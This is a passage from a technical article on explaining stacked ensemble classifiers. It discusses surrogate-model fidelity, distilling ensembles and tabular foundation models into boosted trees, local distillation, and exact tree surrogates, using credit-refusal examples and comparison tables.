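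The stack's outputs for its own training rows can also be misleadingly confident, for the same reason that a meta-learner needs out-of-fold predictions. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) saw an extreme case in *Pocket Foundation Models*, when they distilled foundation models for tables. On a five-class problem, a model that had already seen a row's answer typically put more than 99.9% of the probability on the correct class. Its output contained almost no information beyond the true label, so they used out-of-fold outputs instead.

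### Why 95% agreement is not enough

The simplest measure of how closely a surrogate imitates the original classifier is the share of cases on which both predict the same class. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used this measure in experiments where both models had the same design, and agreement was still always below 100%.

A surrogate that agrees with a stack on 95% of cases may still be wrong about many of the people who most need an explanation. Pratama and Tseng's stack refused 1,098 of the 6,517 test applicants, so even a surrogate that approved everyone would agree with it 83% of the time. A surrogate with 95% agreement would differ from the stack on about 326 applicants. If the stack had refused all of them, the surrogate would approve 30% of the refused applicants and could not be used to explain their refusals.

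A surrogate can also match the stack's outputs while relying on different features. Suppose two yes-or-no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have the same value in 95% of cases, and the stack outputs $x_1$ while the surrogate outputs $x_2$. Their outputs match in 95% of cases, but even then the surrogate attributes the prediction to $x_2$, which the stack never uses.

Comparing numerical outputs is stricter than comparing classes, but it has similar weaknesses. In the regression experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely matched neural networks' outputs but predicted the true outcomes less well than the networks did, because the small part of the output they missed was what made the networks more accurate. Some surrogates did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

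The result also depends on where the analyst compares the models. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) examined surrogates fitted around a single case, as LIME does. The surrogate agreed more closely with the model at points farther from the case, and most of the sampled points were there, so the average score could hide a poor match at the case itself. The analyst can address this by reporting the disagreement for the explained case as well as the average. For a refused applicant, this means running each model once.

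### How much accuracy distillation keeps

Fakoor and colleagues tested their method on 30 data sets. For each training method, they used validation data to choose the best of four model types.

| Task and measure | Ordinary single model | Distilled model | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, % of variance explained | 88.63 | 89.35 | 90.10 |
| Two classes, % correct | 82.85 | 84.21 | 84.40 |
| Several classes, % correct | 80.80 | 82.88 | 83.84 |

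Distillation recovered about half of the stack's advantage in regression, 88% in two-class classification and 68% in classification with more classes. The distilled models were neural networks, forests and boosted trees, so they were still opaque. But they ran up to 10,000 times faster than the stacks, so sampling-based attributions would take much less computation. If the distilled model uses boosted trees, TreeSHAP can explain its output exactly on the scale of the summed trees.

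Recent work mostly distils foundation models. Tanna and colleagues trained XGBoost to imitate TabICLv2 on 153 data sets and report that it retained 96.5% of the best foundation model's AUC. This figure measures accuracy, not how closely XGBoost matches its teacher's predictions, and an ordinary CatBoost model retains about 96%. Distillation raised XGBoost's average AUC from 0.872 to 0.882, closing a little over a quarter of the gap to its teacher's 0.908. The distilled model took 1.9 milliseconds on a CPU, compared with 151 for the teacher on a GPU.

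Distilling an average of three foundation models, which is closer to distilling an ensemble, raised the AUC by only another 0.0006. Distillation can also make performance worse. On a data set with 1,558 features, the distilled model scored 0.950, below both CatBoost (0.978) and the foundation model (0.972).

*Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) reports that distilled LightGBM models retained 98.8% to 99.6% of their teachers' AUC and improved on ordinary LightGBM. Again, using several teachers helped little.

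### Readable students and exact copies

In *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) accept Rudin's argument and try to keep an opaque model's accuracy without explaining the model afterwards. Their method fits a new linear model for every case.

1. Give each training row a weight according to how close the opaque model's prediction for it is to its prediction for the new case.
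2. Add one artificial row, which has the new case's features and the opaque model's prediction as its outcome.
3. Fit a linear model to the weighted rows and use its output as the final prediction.

If the opaque model does not beat an ordinary linear model in cross-validation, the method uses the linear model throughout. On 17 regression data sets, local distillation recovered a median of 94% of the opaque model's advantage over a linear model. The median loss in $R^2$, the share of variance explained, was 0.006.

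The coefficients exactly describe the linear model that produced the prediction, but not why that case got that linear model. The linear model depends on the opaque model twice, through the weights and through the artificial row. In an example that predicts cars' fuel economy, the artificial row typically counted about a sixth as much as all the training rows together. If one of the car's features changed, the opaque model's prediction could change too, and the method would fit new coefficients, so the old ones would misstate the effect of the change. As with a linear meta-learner, the final step is easy to read but depends on an opaque model.

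An exact surrogate never disagrees with the model it copies, but it may be unreadable. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a forest or boosted-tree model into the smallest single tree with identical outputs. Finding that tree is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree is equivalent to the ensemble. The same idea could in principle extend to a stack made only of trees, because its output is also constant within box-shaped regions of the feature space. With many trees, there could be so many regions that even the smallest equivalent tree would be far too large to read. A stack with a neural base learner has no exact tree copy in general, because the network's output can vary continuously.

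### The choices side by side

The table compares the main designs, with costs for explaining one prediction.

| Design | Accuracy | Exactness of the attributions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear meta-learner | Two thirds of the neural stack's gain in New York, no gain in Washington | Exact if the base learners' attributions are exact | One attribution per base learner and baseline |
| Nonlinear meta-learner, end-to-end attribution | Best in the credit study and in both taxi data sets by mean absolute error | Exact with few features, otherwise subject to sampling error | About 68,000 stack evaluations in the credit example |
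| Nonlinear meta-learner, propagated attribution | Same as above | Correct total, but the shares can be wrong however long it runs | One attribution per model and baseline |
| Distilled boosted trees used in place of the stack | Usually between an ordinary single model and the stack | Exact for the distilled model's summed output, not for the stack | Very low, after training the stack and the surrogate |
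| Readable additive model | Close to boosted trees on average, clearly worse on some data sets | Exact on the scale on which the model adds its terms | Almost none |
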